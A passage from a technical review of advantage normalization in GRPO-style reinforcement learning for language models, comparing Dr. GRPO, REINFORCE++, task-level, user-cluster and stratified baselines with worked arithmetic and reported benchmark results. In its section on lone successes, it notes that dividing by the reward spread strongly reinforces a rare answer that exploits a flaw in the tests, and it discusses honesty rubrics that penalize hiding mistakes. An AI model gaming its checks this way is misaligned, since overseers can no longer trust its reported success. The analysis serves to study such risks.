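They also calculated how much of the total update comes from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, these problems supply 13.9% of the update with Dr. GRPO and 24.7% with GRPO, while problems with success rates between 40% and 60% supply 22.8% with Dr. GRPO and 17.5% with GRPO. The difference is much smaller with groups of eight. In a simulated training run, the very hard and very easy problems supplied 14.3% of the update with Dr. GRPO and 17.0% with GRPO.

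Small groups undo part of GRPO's reweighting toward very easy and very hard prompts, because all the rollouts on such prompts often get the same reward and produce no update. With eight rollouts, GRPO's average update is 93% of its large-group value at a success rate of 50% but only 54% at 5%. Reaching 95% takes 11 rollouts at a 50% success rate and 69 at 5%. In Dr. GRPO, small groups shrink the average update by the same proportion at every success rate, because larger updates from groups with mixed rewards make up for the groups that produce none. Its average factor is exactly (G − 1)/G times p(1 − p), where G is the group size and p is the success rate.

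The simulation used 6,000 prompts with success rates drawn from Big-Math, and replaced the language model with one adjustable number per prompt. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Some of this gap may come from larger steps. At a fixed learning rate, GRPO's division by σ at least doubles every update, because σ is never above one half. Replacing groups whose answers all received the same reward, as DAPO does, was fastest per step but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation leaves out the effect that training a language model on one prompt has on the others.

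### A lone success gets √(G − 1)

Division has its largest effect on individual answers when only one rollout succeeds. The mean reward is then 1/G and σ is √(G − 1)/G, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1).

When only one of G rollouts succeeds, its normalized advantage is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 with eight rollouts, 3.87 with 16 and 7.94 with 64. Each failure gets −1/√(G − 1), or −0.38 with eight rollouts. A lone failure among successes gets −√(G − 1). Without dividing by the standard deviation, centering gives a lone success 0.875 in a group of eight and never more than 1 in any group.

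The formula depends only on the rewards. A careful derivation, a lucky guess or a program that exploits a flaw in the tests gets +2.65 if it is the only one of eight answers that the checker accepts. If the other seven are abstentions that score the same as a wrong answer, each gets −0.38, compared with −0.125 under centering alone. When a group has only two reward values, the size of the gap between them cancels out, which can weaken a penalty the designer set deliberately.

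The program averages over all the rollouts, so a bigger group does not make the whole update bigger. With one success, σ falls from 0.33 in a group of eight to 0.12 in a group of 64, but a rare behavior's effect on training depends on its average influence over many groups. If the model can earn reward on a prompt only through something it does once in a hundred attempts, dividing by σ multiplies the average update by about 3 with groups of eight, and by about 10 in the large-group limit. When half the attempts succeed, it multiplies the update by about 2. Dividing by σ therefore speeds up the learning of rare successes, including ones the designer did not intend, relative to common ones.

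### Are advantages on hard questions too low?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, make a separate claim about subtracting the mean rather than dividing by the spread. They define an answer's true advantage as its reward minus the model's exact success rate p on the question, and compare it with the centered advantage, which subtracts the group's average reward instead. They prove that the centered advantage is too low on average when p is below one half and too high when p is above one half. They conclude that training learns too little from hard questions and exploits easy ones too much.

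Yang and colleagues' theorem covers only groups with mixed results. On a hard prompt, leaving out the groups in which every answer is wrong raises the average success rate of the groups that remain. With p = 0.05 and eight rollouts, the mixed groups have an average success rate of 0.149, about three times the true rate. On average, the baseline is therefore too high and the advantages are too low. When p is below 1/G, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, because at least one success puts the group's success rate at 1/G or more. For groups of two to eight and success rates spread evenly below 25%, Yang and colleagues put the probability of an advantage that is too low above 78%.

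Without the restriction to mixed groups, the average error is zero, as their own proof shows. They justify the restriction by noting that silent groups produce no update, so leaving them out does not change training. But then the average update over all groups is what matters, and its relation to the true gradient does not depend on difficulty. The same hard prompt shows how the errors balance:

| Answer (p = 0.05, G = 8) | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average in all groups |
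|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.950 | +0.831 | +0.831 |
| Wrong | −0.050 | −0.145 | −0.044 |

Right answers get almost exactly 7/8 of the reinforcement they should. This is the constant factor by which centering differs from RLOO, a bias that *Le Critique* (2026) calls "not too problematic". Wrong answers in mixed groups get nearly three times the penalty they should, but about 70% of wrong answers are in silent groups and get no penalty. Averaged over all groups, the penalty for wrong answers is also 7/8 of the true value.

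Hard questions would not lose influence even if training redrew answers to each prompt until it got a mixed group. Only about a third of groups are mixed in this example, so the average update from a mixed group is about 2.6 times the true gradient. The same is true at p = 0.95. The theorem is correct, but it does not imply that training learns too little from hard questions.

Yang and colleagues also propose a correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). After each batch, it updates an estimate of the model's overall success rate, called the anchor. If a group's success rate is below the anchor, HA-DW increases the advantages of right answers and shrinks the penalties on wrong ones. Above the anchor, it does the reverse. The multiplier is e^M or e^(−M), where M is the distance between the group's success rate and the anchor, times a constant.

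With an anchor of 0.5 and one right answer in eight, M is 0.375. Leaving out the constant, HA-DW multiplies the right answer's advantage by 1.45 and the wrong answers' advantages by 0.69. Under GRPO, this raises the right answer's advantage from 2.65 to 3.85, and the eight advantages no longer add up to zero. The gap between the right and wrong answers' advantages grows by 36%, so the prompt also gains influence.

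Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO (a variant that uses one probability ratio per answer) and trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with each. HA-DW raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations. The 4-billion-parameter model, for example, averaged 46.5% with GRPO alone and 48.7% with HA-DW added. On one benchmark, that model gained 3.4 points on the hardest problems and scored about the same on the rest. Scores on two programming benchmarks also rose.

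These results support reweighting by difficulty, but they do not show that the gains came from correcting the bias in the theorem. A fixed anchor of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 already brought the 4-billion-parameter model to between 47.8% and 48.1%. The gains fit the simpler explanation that rewarding rare successes more strongly helps on mathematics. Li and colleagues also found this with equal weights on the contrast.

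### Division as a step size for each prompt

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing by σ gives each prompt a suitable step size. An optimizer can take long steps where the slope changes slowly but needs short ones where it changes quickly. In a simplified model, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p, meaning how quickly its slope changes, is at most a constant times p(1 − p). Very easy and very hard prompts therefore have little curvature, and dividing by σ lengthens the steps there.

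The analysis assumes one right answer per question, exact gradients and a fixed set of features whose weights training adjusts. It also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so training on one prompt does not affect the others. GRPO's upper bound on convergence is then the bound without division by σ, multiplied by a factor of 2.5 times the average σ over prompts and training steps. GRPO has the better bound when the average σ is below 0.4, the value of σ at a success rate of 20% or 80%. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the factor fell below 1 early and ended at 0.47. Comparing two upper bounds does not prove that one method is faster, and a lower bound on the time to converge would be stronger evidence.

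Whether division only changes the step size depends on whether the gradients from different prompts are orthogonal. If they are, training on one prompt doesn't affect the others, and a prompt's weight changes only how fast the model improves on it. Otherwise, the weights also affect which prompts the model improves on while getting worse on others, as in the example with the 5% and 50% questions. Ge and colleagues measured gradients on GSM8K and found them nearly orthogonal at the start but increasingly coupled as training went on, so the step-size explanation fits early training better than late training.

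One experiment compared dividing by the spread of rewards within each prompt, dividing by the spread across the whole batch, and centering alone, with everything else the same. On GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of eight, the three methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, dividing by the prompt's spread led centering alone in accuracy by about 3 points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones. The lead then narrowed but did not disappear. Accuracy was measured on the training questions, so the lead shows faster learning rather than better generalization.

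At 7 billion parameters, the results depended on how hard the training problems were. When the model trained on harder problems, dividing by the prompt's spread eventually scored highest on a separate competition benchmark, in a single run. When the model had already solved most of the training problems, the three methods were indistinguishable over three runs. Ge and colleagues expected this because most groups gave no training signal and the remaining prompts had similar spreads, so dividing by the spread would change little.

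In that second setting, another of their methods, IS-GRPO, did better than centering alone. It samples prompts in proportion to their estimated σ, then divides by σ as GRPO does. The two factors cancel on average, so IS-GRPO approximately maximizes the plain success rate, as Dr. GRPO does. The benefit is that it stops using rollouts on prompts the model has already solved. A method can therefore use σ to learn faster without giving very easy and very hard questions extra weight in the objective.

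### Which methods keep the division

GRPO, DAPO and GSPO keep the division, while GPG, another 2025 method that Li and colleagues describe as a simplified form of REINFORCE, drops it. These examples do not show which choice is more common in large-scale training, because a method's published formula does not establish what a company uses to train its released models.

Liu and colleagues published a complete recipe without the division. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO on the harder MATH problems for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the best result at the time for a model of its size. This shows that training without the division can work, but the recipe also used a carefully chosen prompt format and question set, so the score does not isolate the effect of dropping the division.

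## What happens when answers are compared across a batch or a task type?

A method that divides advantages by the spread of rewards can measure that spread over the whole batch or over all prompts of one task type, instead of within a single prompt. Using either larger group removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to very easy and very hard questions. But when a batch mixes tasks and the method uses one spread for the whole batch, how much the model learns from each task depends on the scale of that task's rewards.

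### A math prompt and an honesty prompt

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of answers to two prompts. For a math prompt, a checker gives a score of 1 to half the answers and 0 to the other half. The answers to the second prompt get honesty scores from a rubric, with half receiving 0.7 and the other half 0.6. Subtracting each prompt's mean score gives the math answers advantages of ±0.5 and the honesty answers advantages of ±0.05. The standard deviation of all the advantages is √((0.5² + 0.05²)/2), or about 0.355.

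| Divide by | Math answers | Honesty answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Dr. GRPO) | ±0.5 | ±0.05 |
| Each prompt's own spread (GRPO) | ±1 | ±1 |
| Each task type's spread | ±1 | ±1 |
| One spread for the whole batch | ±1.41 | ±0.14 |

When advantages are divided by one shared spread, the honesty signal is ten times weaker than the math signal. The ratio is the same without the division, because dividing all the advantages by the same number doesn't change their proportions. This ratio is calculated rather than observed, and none of the experiments below used an honesty rubric.

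Whether the tenfold gap is a problem depends on what the scores mean. The rubric may use only a narrow part of its scale, so that an answer that hides a mistake gets 0.6 and one that admits it gets 0.7. Dividing by a shared spread then almost removes a signal the designer wanted. But if the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 is only grading noise, dividing by the prompt's own spread gives that noise as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong math answer. GRPO would assign advantages of ±1 even to scores of 0.600 and 0.601.

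### REINFORCE++ and the whole batch

The plain version of REINFORCE++ subtracts a KL penalty from each reward, then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch's spread. Without the KL penalty, the batch mean in the example is 0.575, so the two kinds of honesty answer get advantages of +0.07 and +0.34. Both are positive, but the average update still favors the better answer because replacing a prompt mean with a batch mean adds only noise. The second version avoids this noise by subtracting each prompt's mean before dividing by the batch's spread, so it needs several answers per prompt.

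In GRPO, no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight, whatever their rewards. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that advantages explode if all answers to a prompt get similar rewards and the spread approaches zero. Dividing by a small spread does enlarge tiny differences, as with the honesty scores. A batch of 1,024 answers has a much more stable spread, so dividing by it changes the length of the update but hardly its direction.

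Dividing advantages by the batch-wide spread of rewards can still matter late in training. If a model answers half of all questions correctly, the spread of right-or-wrong rewards is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. At 99% correct, the spread is about 0.1, and advantages grow about tenfold. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes this effect in a PPO-style method, where a critic supplies the baseline. Removing the division kept advantages small as the model got better at its training questions. Training reward stayed about the same, and scores improved on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held out for validation.

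Hu and colleagues compared REINFORCE++ with GRPO in several settings:

- **Chat.** An 8-billion-parameter model trained with one answer per prompt scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, against 46.8 for GRPO with four answers per prompt.
- **Logic puzzles.** REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7. On puzzles with eight characters, more than any in training, the scores were 36 and 20. GRPO did slightly better on the easiest puzzles.
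- **Mathematics with Python tools.** The version that centers by prompt averaged 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO. It also used a different KL penalty, so the gain may not come from the normalization.

Hu and colleagues also compared GRPO and REINFORCE++ after training on only 30 competition questions. GRPO reached 95% on those questions but solved none of the following year's on the first attempt and only 0.4% within 16 attempts. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training questions, but solved 2.5% of the new ones on the first attempt and 40% within 16. But GRPO had fitted the training questions much more closely by then, so some of the difference may reflect how far training had gone. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, which compared the two kinds of normalization in experiments at a scale of 16,000 GPU-hours and found the batch-level kind slightly better.

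Each of their own experiments used only one kind of training reward. The results therefore support using a batch-wide spread when rewards share a scale, but they do not show what happens to a task with a narrow range of scores in a mixed batch.

### One spread for each task type

*GoLongRL* uses a training set of about 23,000 prompts in nine task types, each with its own reward, such as exact match for finding a fact or word overlap with a reference for a summary. The method centers rewards within each prompt, then divides them by the root mean square of the prompt-level spreads within the task type.

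Dividing by the task's spread preserves the difference in weight between easier and harder prompts within a task. Suppose the math task also has a harder prompt, with one right answer in eight. The two prompt spreads are 0.5 and 0.33, so the task's spread is 0.42. The lone right answer gets +2.06 instead of GRPO's +2.65, and answers to the easier prompt get ±1.18 instead of ±1. The contrast between right and wrong answers counts 2.3 times as much on the easier prompt as on the harder one, the same ratio as with no division. Under GRPO the ratio is 1.5. The honesty answers still get ±1 because they belong to another task type.

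To check whether this evens out the tasks, GoLongRL measured the average size of the advantages in each of the nine task types. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of these averages divided by their mean, was 0.54 with centering alone, 0.34 with GRPO and 0.18 with task-level division. The 0.54 figure shows that advantage sizes can differ widely between tasks in a real mixture, but not how much this affects what the model learns.

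The training results are less clear. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.2 on six long-document benchmarks with GRPO and 63.0 with the new method. It gained 4.5 points on a test that requires combining many documents but lost 2.0 on a retrieval test. The new method also reweights answers by difficulty, and with two of the four settings tested for estimating difficulty, its average fell below GRPO's, to 61.3 and 61.5. The main comparison therefore does not show whether task-level division helps by itself.

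Another problem is that a batch may contain too few prompts from a rare task to compare. Summaries make up only 0.5% of the training set, so a batch of 128 prompts contains fewer than one on average, and a summary prompt will often be the only one in its batch. If the method measures the spread for each task type within the current batch, it then divides by that prompt's own spread, as GRPO does.

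A running estimate avoids this. In *OneThinker*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and videos, locate objects and events, and track and outline objects. Their method, EMA-GRPO, also centers rewards by prompt. It keeps running averages of the reward and the squared reward for each task and uses them to compute the spread of that task's rewards. Each step keeps 99% of the old average, so the influence of any one batch halves about every 69 steps.

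EMA-GRPO measures the spread of all rewards in a task, including differences between prompts, whereas GoLongRL measures only how much rewards differ among answers to the same prompt. If the model solves half of a task's prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, EMA-GRPO divides by 0.5 and GoLongRL by 0.3. EMA-GRPO therefore gives less weight than GoLongRL does to tasks whose prompts vary widely in difficulty.

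Feng and colleagues compared three ways of computing advantages, starting from the same model. Each score is an average over the benchmarks for that task, and higher is better.

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | EMA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Locating events in time | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Locating objects in images | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Locating in both space and time | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
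| Tracking | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Outlining objects | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

EMA-GRPO did best on all six, which is the clearest evidence here for task-level division, although the comparison does not include repeated runs. The results give less support to Feng and colleagues' explanation that, without division, right-or-wrong rewards such as those for mathematics dominate and graded rewards for locating objects lose influence. Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO on tracking and on locating objects in images, and trailed it by at most 1.1 points elsewhere.

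Task-level division also depends on how the designer labels tasks. If the honesty and math prompts have the same label, they share a spread, and the honesty signal is again ten times weaker. The same could happen to questions meant to teach abstention if the designer labels them as general question answering and scores them on a narrower scale.

### How silent groups change the task mix

Even when every task has a comparable spread, tasks can differ in how many of their prompts produce any signal. Suppose a batch has 100 prompts from each of two tasks, and 70 prompts from the first task and 20 from the second produce no signal. Discarding those prompts leaves 30 from the first task and 80 from the second, so the first task's share drops from 50% to 27%. If the program refills the batch from the same mixture, the new prompts it keeps have the same imbalance.

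Silent groups contribute no reward signal even if they stay in the batch, so discarding them does not cause the imbalance. Either way, the model learns from a different mixture of tasks than the designer chose. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that sampling a weak task more often can therefore fail to help it, because the task still has little influence if most of its groups are silent.

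Their method still compares answers only within each prompt, but it controls how many informative groups each task contributes. A sampler sets a target for each task, draws extra prompts from tasks with many uninformative groups, and stops when it reaches the targets or runs out of budget. In the example, getting 100 informative groups from each task would take about 333 prompts from the first task and 125 from the second.

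The method also adjusts the targets during training, giving more weight to tasks with low rewards or slow improvement. It measures performance by reward rather than by GRPO's training objective, because that objective can be zero whether the model gets everything right or everything wrong.

Ramesh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on nine versions of arithmetic, logic and pattern puzzles. At the setting that most favored weak tasks, accuracy on the worst task was 16 points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, but average accuracy fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a mixture of mathematics, science questions and pattern puzzles, accuracy on the worst task was 12.6 points higher than with DAPO. The method reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25% in 5.5 hours, while DAPO took 13.3 hours. These gains come from the sampler and the changing weights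 together.

Choosing tasks by the size of their advantages can also favor tasks on which the model isn't improving. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *PAC* that highly variable rewards can produce large advantages without any improvement, so their sampler also considers whether a task's average reward has been rising.

An honesty rubric with finely graded scores rarely produces exact ties, so most of its groups remain in the batch, even if the score differences are noise. With a pass-or-fail honesty check, a type of question drops out once the model always passes or always fails it, and questions from the rest of the mixture take its place.

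### Comparing answers within a group of users

Reward scales can also differ between users, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO favors majority preferences and suppresses minority ones, for example when the majority's rewards average about 0.8 and the minority's about 0.3. The paper's method, P-GRPO, sorts users into clusters and keeps a running mean and spread of each cluster's past rewards. It uses these instead of the mean and spread of the current group.

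However, in their setup the prompt describes the user, and every answer in a group is for that user. GRPO therefore already compares a minority user's answers only with each other, not with the majority's average. Using the cluster's mean instead shifts every advantage in a group by the same amount, which adds noise but does not change the average update. Only the change in spread alters the weights.

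The paper gives a worked example meant to show how P-GRPO corrects GRPO. Three preference groups have success rates of 90%, 10% and 50%, and GRPO gives them average absolute advantages of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. But P-GRPO's formula gives the same values if all prompts in a preference group have the same success rate. The two methods weight prompts differently only when prompts within a preference group differ in difficulty, so P-GRPO resembles task-level division with users in place of tasks.

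*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) analyzes a case where the concern does apply, because one comparison group pools answers for different users. The baseline and spread can then both be wrong for each user. If the two groups in the first example contributed equally, the pooled mean would be 0.55, and a minority user's answer scoring 0.5 would get a negative advantage even though it was unusually good for that user. If the model can see which user it is answering, the wrong baseline mostly adds noise, but the pooled spread still gives less weight to users whose scores vary little.

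Wang and colleagues tested P-GRPO by training an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the next movie a user would watch, with users grouped into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with GRPO to 75.7%, while the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.3 points. Most of the benefit was therefore a general improvement rather than a gain specific to the worst-served users, who are not necessarily a minority. In another comparison, with four movies to choose from, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%.

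The gain depended on how users were clustered, since assigning them to clusters at random removed it. Using a single cluster, which Wang and colleagues treat as equivalent to REINFORCE++, also did worse than using ten. Measuring each cluster's spread only within the current batch gave 73.7% accuracy and a gap of 11.2 points between clusters, so the longer history improved accuracy but did not narrow the gap.

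### Comparing an answer with the prompt's own history

A running average can also replace the group for each prompt. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) estimate each prompt's success rate from eight initial answers, then update the estimate with one new answer whenever the prompt comes up again. Older results lose influence faster when the model has changed more. If the estimate is 0.2, a right answer gets an advantage of +0.8 and a wrong one gets −0.2, before the method normalizes advantages across the batch.

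The estimate does not depend on the new answer, so it does not change the average update. With this estimate, a prompt can produce a signal even when all its recent answers got the same reward. In Xu and Ding's GRPO run, the share of answers in groups that gave no signal rose from about 60% to over 80%.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python and tested it on five competition benchmarks. When the most common of 32 answers was taken as the final answer, accuracy was 63.8% with their method and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of individual answers was almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%. Their method also samples medium-difficulty prompts more often, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the running average.

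With that sampling, the program draws a prompt with a 50% success rate about twice as often as one with a 5% success rate. It also doesn't divide the advantage by the spread of rewards on that prompt, so gains on the 50% prompt count about twice as much as gains on the 5% prompt. GRPO gives more weight to gains on the 5% prompt.

Tracking a running average of a prompt's past rewards also doesn't help the model discover a behavior it never tries, such as abstaining. If the model always answers a question wrongly, the average settles at the reward for a wrong answer. Each new wrong answer then has an advantage of zero before batch normalization, as it would in a group where every answer gets the same reward.

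## What happens when answers are grouped by what the model did?

If training compares each answer only with answers that took the same approach, the model learns to carry out each approach better but gets no direct signal about which approach to take. The average update therefore differs from the one given by a baseline shared across approaches. Most of the evidence comes from agents that decide how often to use a search engine.

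### Comparing searches with searches

Zhu and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the reference. Stratified GRPO samples eight rollouts per prompt and groups those with the same number of searches into a stratum. It then subtracts the stratum's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in that stratum.

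Their argument starts from an identity. If μ is the mean reward of the whole group and μₖ the mean reward of stratum k, then for any rollout in that stratum

r − μ = (r − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ).

The first term compares the rollout with others that searched equally often. The second term is the same for every rollout in the stratum, so in a low-scoring stratum it lowers the advantage of every rollout, including the good ones. Zhu and colleagues call this term cross-stratum bias. They argue that a rollout with no searches and one with three are too different to share a baseline, and that a shared baseline discourages the model from exploring strategies with several searches. They also prove that removing the second term reduces the variance of the advantages by the variance between the stratum means.

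The full method blends the stratified advantage with GRPO's ordinary one. The table shows average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3 | 29.2 |
| Stratified advantage only | 36.7 | 39.9 |
| Stratified GRPO (blended) | 41.6 | 40.5 |

The blended method beat GRPO by 8.3 points on the base model and 11.3 on the instruction-tuned one. The second gap overstates the method's advantage, because GRPO's training collapsed on that model. The blended method's lead there over the best of the other methods, which scored 33.1, was 7.4 points. On the base model, nearly all of the gain came from questions that require combining several facts. Half of the gain came from one benchmark, Bamboogle, where the score rose from 12.9 to 42.7. The base model settled at about one search per question with GRPO and about 2.5 with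 the blended method.

### Doing better and choosing better

These results show that the method works for search agents, but not that the term it removes is a bias. Suppose the model takes approach k with probability pₖ and earns μₖ on average when it does. Its expected reward is Σ pₖμₖ, and by the product rule the gradient has two parts:

∇ Σ pₖμₖ = Σ pₖ∇μₖ + Σ μₖ∇pₖ.

The first part improves how well the model carries out each approach, and the second shifts probability toward the approaches that earn more reward. Because the probabilities add up to one, the second part also equals Σ (μₖ − μ)∇pₖ, where μ is now the expected reward over all approaches. Zhu and colleagues call the factor μₖ − μ cross-stratum bias. It measures how much better or worse than average an approach is, which is the information needed to choose between approaches.

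A theorem in the same paper confirms that stratification removes this part. Apart from a small constant in the denominator, the average update with stratified advantages is

Σ (pₖ/σₖ) ∇μₖ,

where σₖ is the spread of rewards within stratum k. This is the first part of the gradient with new weights, and nothing remains of the second. The proof itself notes that "the structural part of the gradient is eliminated" at this step. Zhu and colleagues describe their estimator as asymptotically unbiased, but they mean unbiased for this weighted sum, not for the gradient of expected reward.

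*Sample What You Say* (2026) bases the usual guarantee for baselines on their independence from the rollout's own outcome. A stratum mean lacks this guarantee because the model's behavior determines which mean applies. The variance result has a similar weakness, since part of the variance that stratification removes is signal.

A toy model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) isolates the second part. The model is a weighted mixture of fixed policies, and training can change only the weights, so the first part of the gradient is zero. Gradient ascent moves all the weight to the policies with the highest reward. If training compared each answer only with others from the same policy, the weights would not change.

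### Four searched, four did not

Suppose the model searched in four of eight rollouts for a prompt, and three of those four were right. It did not search in the other four, and one of them was right. The group mean is 0.5, and the stratum means are 0.75 with search and 0.25 without.

| Rollouts | Ordinary centering | Centering within strata |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, right (3) | +0.5 each | +0.25 each |
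| Searched, wrong (1) | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| **Net for searching** | **+1** | **0** |
| Did not search, right (1) | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Did not search, wrong (3) | −0.5 each | −0.25 each |
| **Net for not searching** | **−1** | **0** |

Searching succeeded three times as often, and its net advantage is +1 with ordinary centering but 0 with centering within strata. Centering within strata would give 0 even if every search had succeeded and every other attempt had failed, because advantages measured from a stratum's own mean always add up to zero, whether or not they are divided by the stratum's spread.

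The model may still start to search more or less often, regardless of whether searching helps. The same weights produce the search queries and the decision to search, so learning to write better queries can spill over and make searching more common.

Holding back the second part of the gradient can still help early in training. A model that has not yet learned to use several searches will often do worse with them than with one, so ordinary centering makes multi-search rollouts rarer before the model has had enough practice. Stratification keeps training the model on these rollouts without penalizing it for using several searches. It helps less with behaviors the model almost never tries, because the theorem weights each stratum by its probability pₖ.

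### Why blending helps

The blended advantage is α times the stratified advantage plus (1 − α) times GRPO's, with α set to 0.6 for the base model and 0.8 for the instruction-tuned one. The stratified part sums to zero within each stratum, so any net push toward searching comes from GRPO's part. In the example, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation of 0.5, which turns the net advantage of +1 into +2. Blending reduces this to +0.8 for the base model and +0.4 for the instruction-tuned one.

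The model therefore still learns which approach works better, but more slowly relative to learning how to carry each one out. GRPO gives these two parts of the gradient equal weight. In the example, blending gives choosing between approaches 37% of the weight of carrying them out when α is 0.6, and 18% when α is 0.8.

Zhu and colleagues instead justify blending as a way to compensate for small strata. Splitting eight rollouts by search count often leaves only one or two in a stratum, which makes the stratum's mean and spread unreliable, and a rollout alone in its stratum gets an advantage of zero.

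The ablation does not show which of the two explanations is right. Blending added 4.9 points on the base model but 0.6 on the instruction-tuned one, where the score on one benchmark fell from 41.0 to 37.3. On the base model, stratification alone scored 1.5 to 2.7 points below GRPO on all three benchmarks of single-fact questions, and blending recovered most or all of the loss. This could happen if the model had no signal about when another search is worthwhile, but Zhu and colleagues report search counts only for GRPO and the blended method, not for stratification alone.

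### Separating the two comparisons

Other methods compare answers within approaches and between approaches separately. In *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem and split them in half, either by length or by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its next token. They then compared each answer's reward with the mean reward of either its own half or the other half.

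When the halves are the same size, the average of these two advantages equals the ordinary centered advantage. In the search example, searching gets a net advantage of +2 when compared with the opposite half and 0 when compared with its own half, for an average of +1.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each comparison alone. The table shows accuracy when they split the answers by entropy.

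| Comparison | Mathematics | Logic puzzles | Hardest logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own half only | 54.7 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| All answers (Dr. GRPO) | 55.7 | 26.2 | 15.1 |
| Opposite half only | 57.6 | 25.7 | 14.9 |

Training reward declined significantly when the model learned only from comparisons within each half. This fits the theory, since such an update no longer directly favors the better half. But the same model did best on the logic puzzles, which it had not trained on, so higher training reward does not always mean better performance on other tasks. The pattern also depended on how Chen and colleagues split the answers. When they split by length, comparison with the opposite half did best on logic puzzles, scoring 29.5. When they split at random, comparison with the opposite half only matched Dr. GRPO on mathematics, so the gain from the entropy split did not come from splitting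 alone.

*RouteWeaver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps both comparisons but applies them to different tokens. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by calling other models from a pool of six. The model first chooses one of three modes: call one model once, call models one after another, or organize them into a workflow with assigned roles. The tokens that name the mode get an advantage based on μₖ − μ, and the tokens that carry it out get one based on r − μₖ. Both advantages are normalized by the spread of rewards across the whole group.

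This division preserves both parts of the gradient. It also removes some noise, because the difference between modes no longer adds to the advantage of every word the model writes after choosing a mode.

Wang and colleagues' model averaged 61.4% accuracy, compared with 58.8% when they trained it with ordinary GRPO. With GRPO, the model chose successive calls for 82% of questions. With separate advantages, it divided its choices 35%, 41% and 24% among the three modes and matched them closely to the task, using a workflow for 99% of logical reasoning questions and a single call for 96% of factual recall questions. The method also averages the loss over mode tokens separately so that the many other tokens don't outweigh them, which may account for some of the gain.

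A second ablation supports the concern about exploration. In the full method, the training program assigns the mode at first and gradually hands the choice to the model. When the model chose freely from the start, it ended up making a single call for every question, and accuracy fell to 55.6%. *RouteWeaver* addresses this problem by scheduling when the model learns to choose a mode, a skill that pure stratification never teaches directly.

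Two earlier methods make a similar separation for models that decide whether to reason before answering. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) adds an advantage to the token that selects the better mode, and *Thinkless* (2025) separates the training signal for the mode-selecting token from the signal for the response. Both rely on a specific token that marks the choice. A model that reasons for a page and then says it doesn't know may have made that decision gradually, so there may be no single token to credit.

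### Strategies that are part of the prompt

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, use one number, λ, to control how much the comparison between subgroups counts. They call μₖ − μ the subgroup offset and set the baseline to

b = μ + λ(μₖ − μ).

With λ = 0, the baseline is the ordinary group mean, and with λ = 1 it is the subgroup's own mean. Positive values, called Alignment, move each rollout's advantage toward its standing within its subgroup. Negative values, called Contrast, raise the advantages of all rollouts in above-average subgroups and lower those in below-average subgroups. In the search example, λ = 0.3 reduces the net advantage of searching from +1 to +0.7, and λ = −0.3 increases it to +1.3.

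Their subgroups are solution strategies for mathematics problems. The model proposes several strategies for a problem, and the program selects four distinct ones, puts each into the context, and samples eight rollouts that follow it. The fair comparison for λ is therefore an anchor that uses the same sampling with λ = 0. The table shows averages over four competition benchmarks for models of 8 and 7 billion parameters. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share of problems that at least one of 16 attempts solves.

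| Method | Qwen3-8B pass@1 | Qwen3-8B pass@16 | Olmo3-7B pass@1 | Olmo3-7B pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, no strategies | 23.5 | 52.0 | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| Anchor (λ = 0) | 22.3 | 50.0 | 29.0 | 55.3 |
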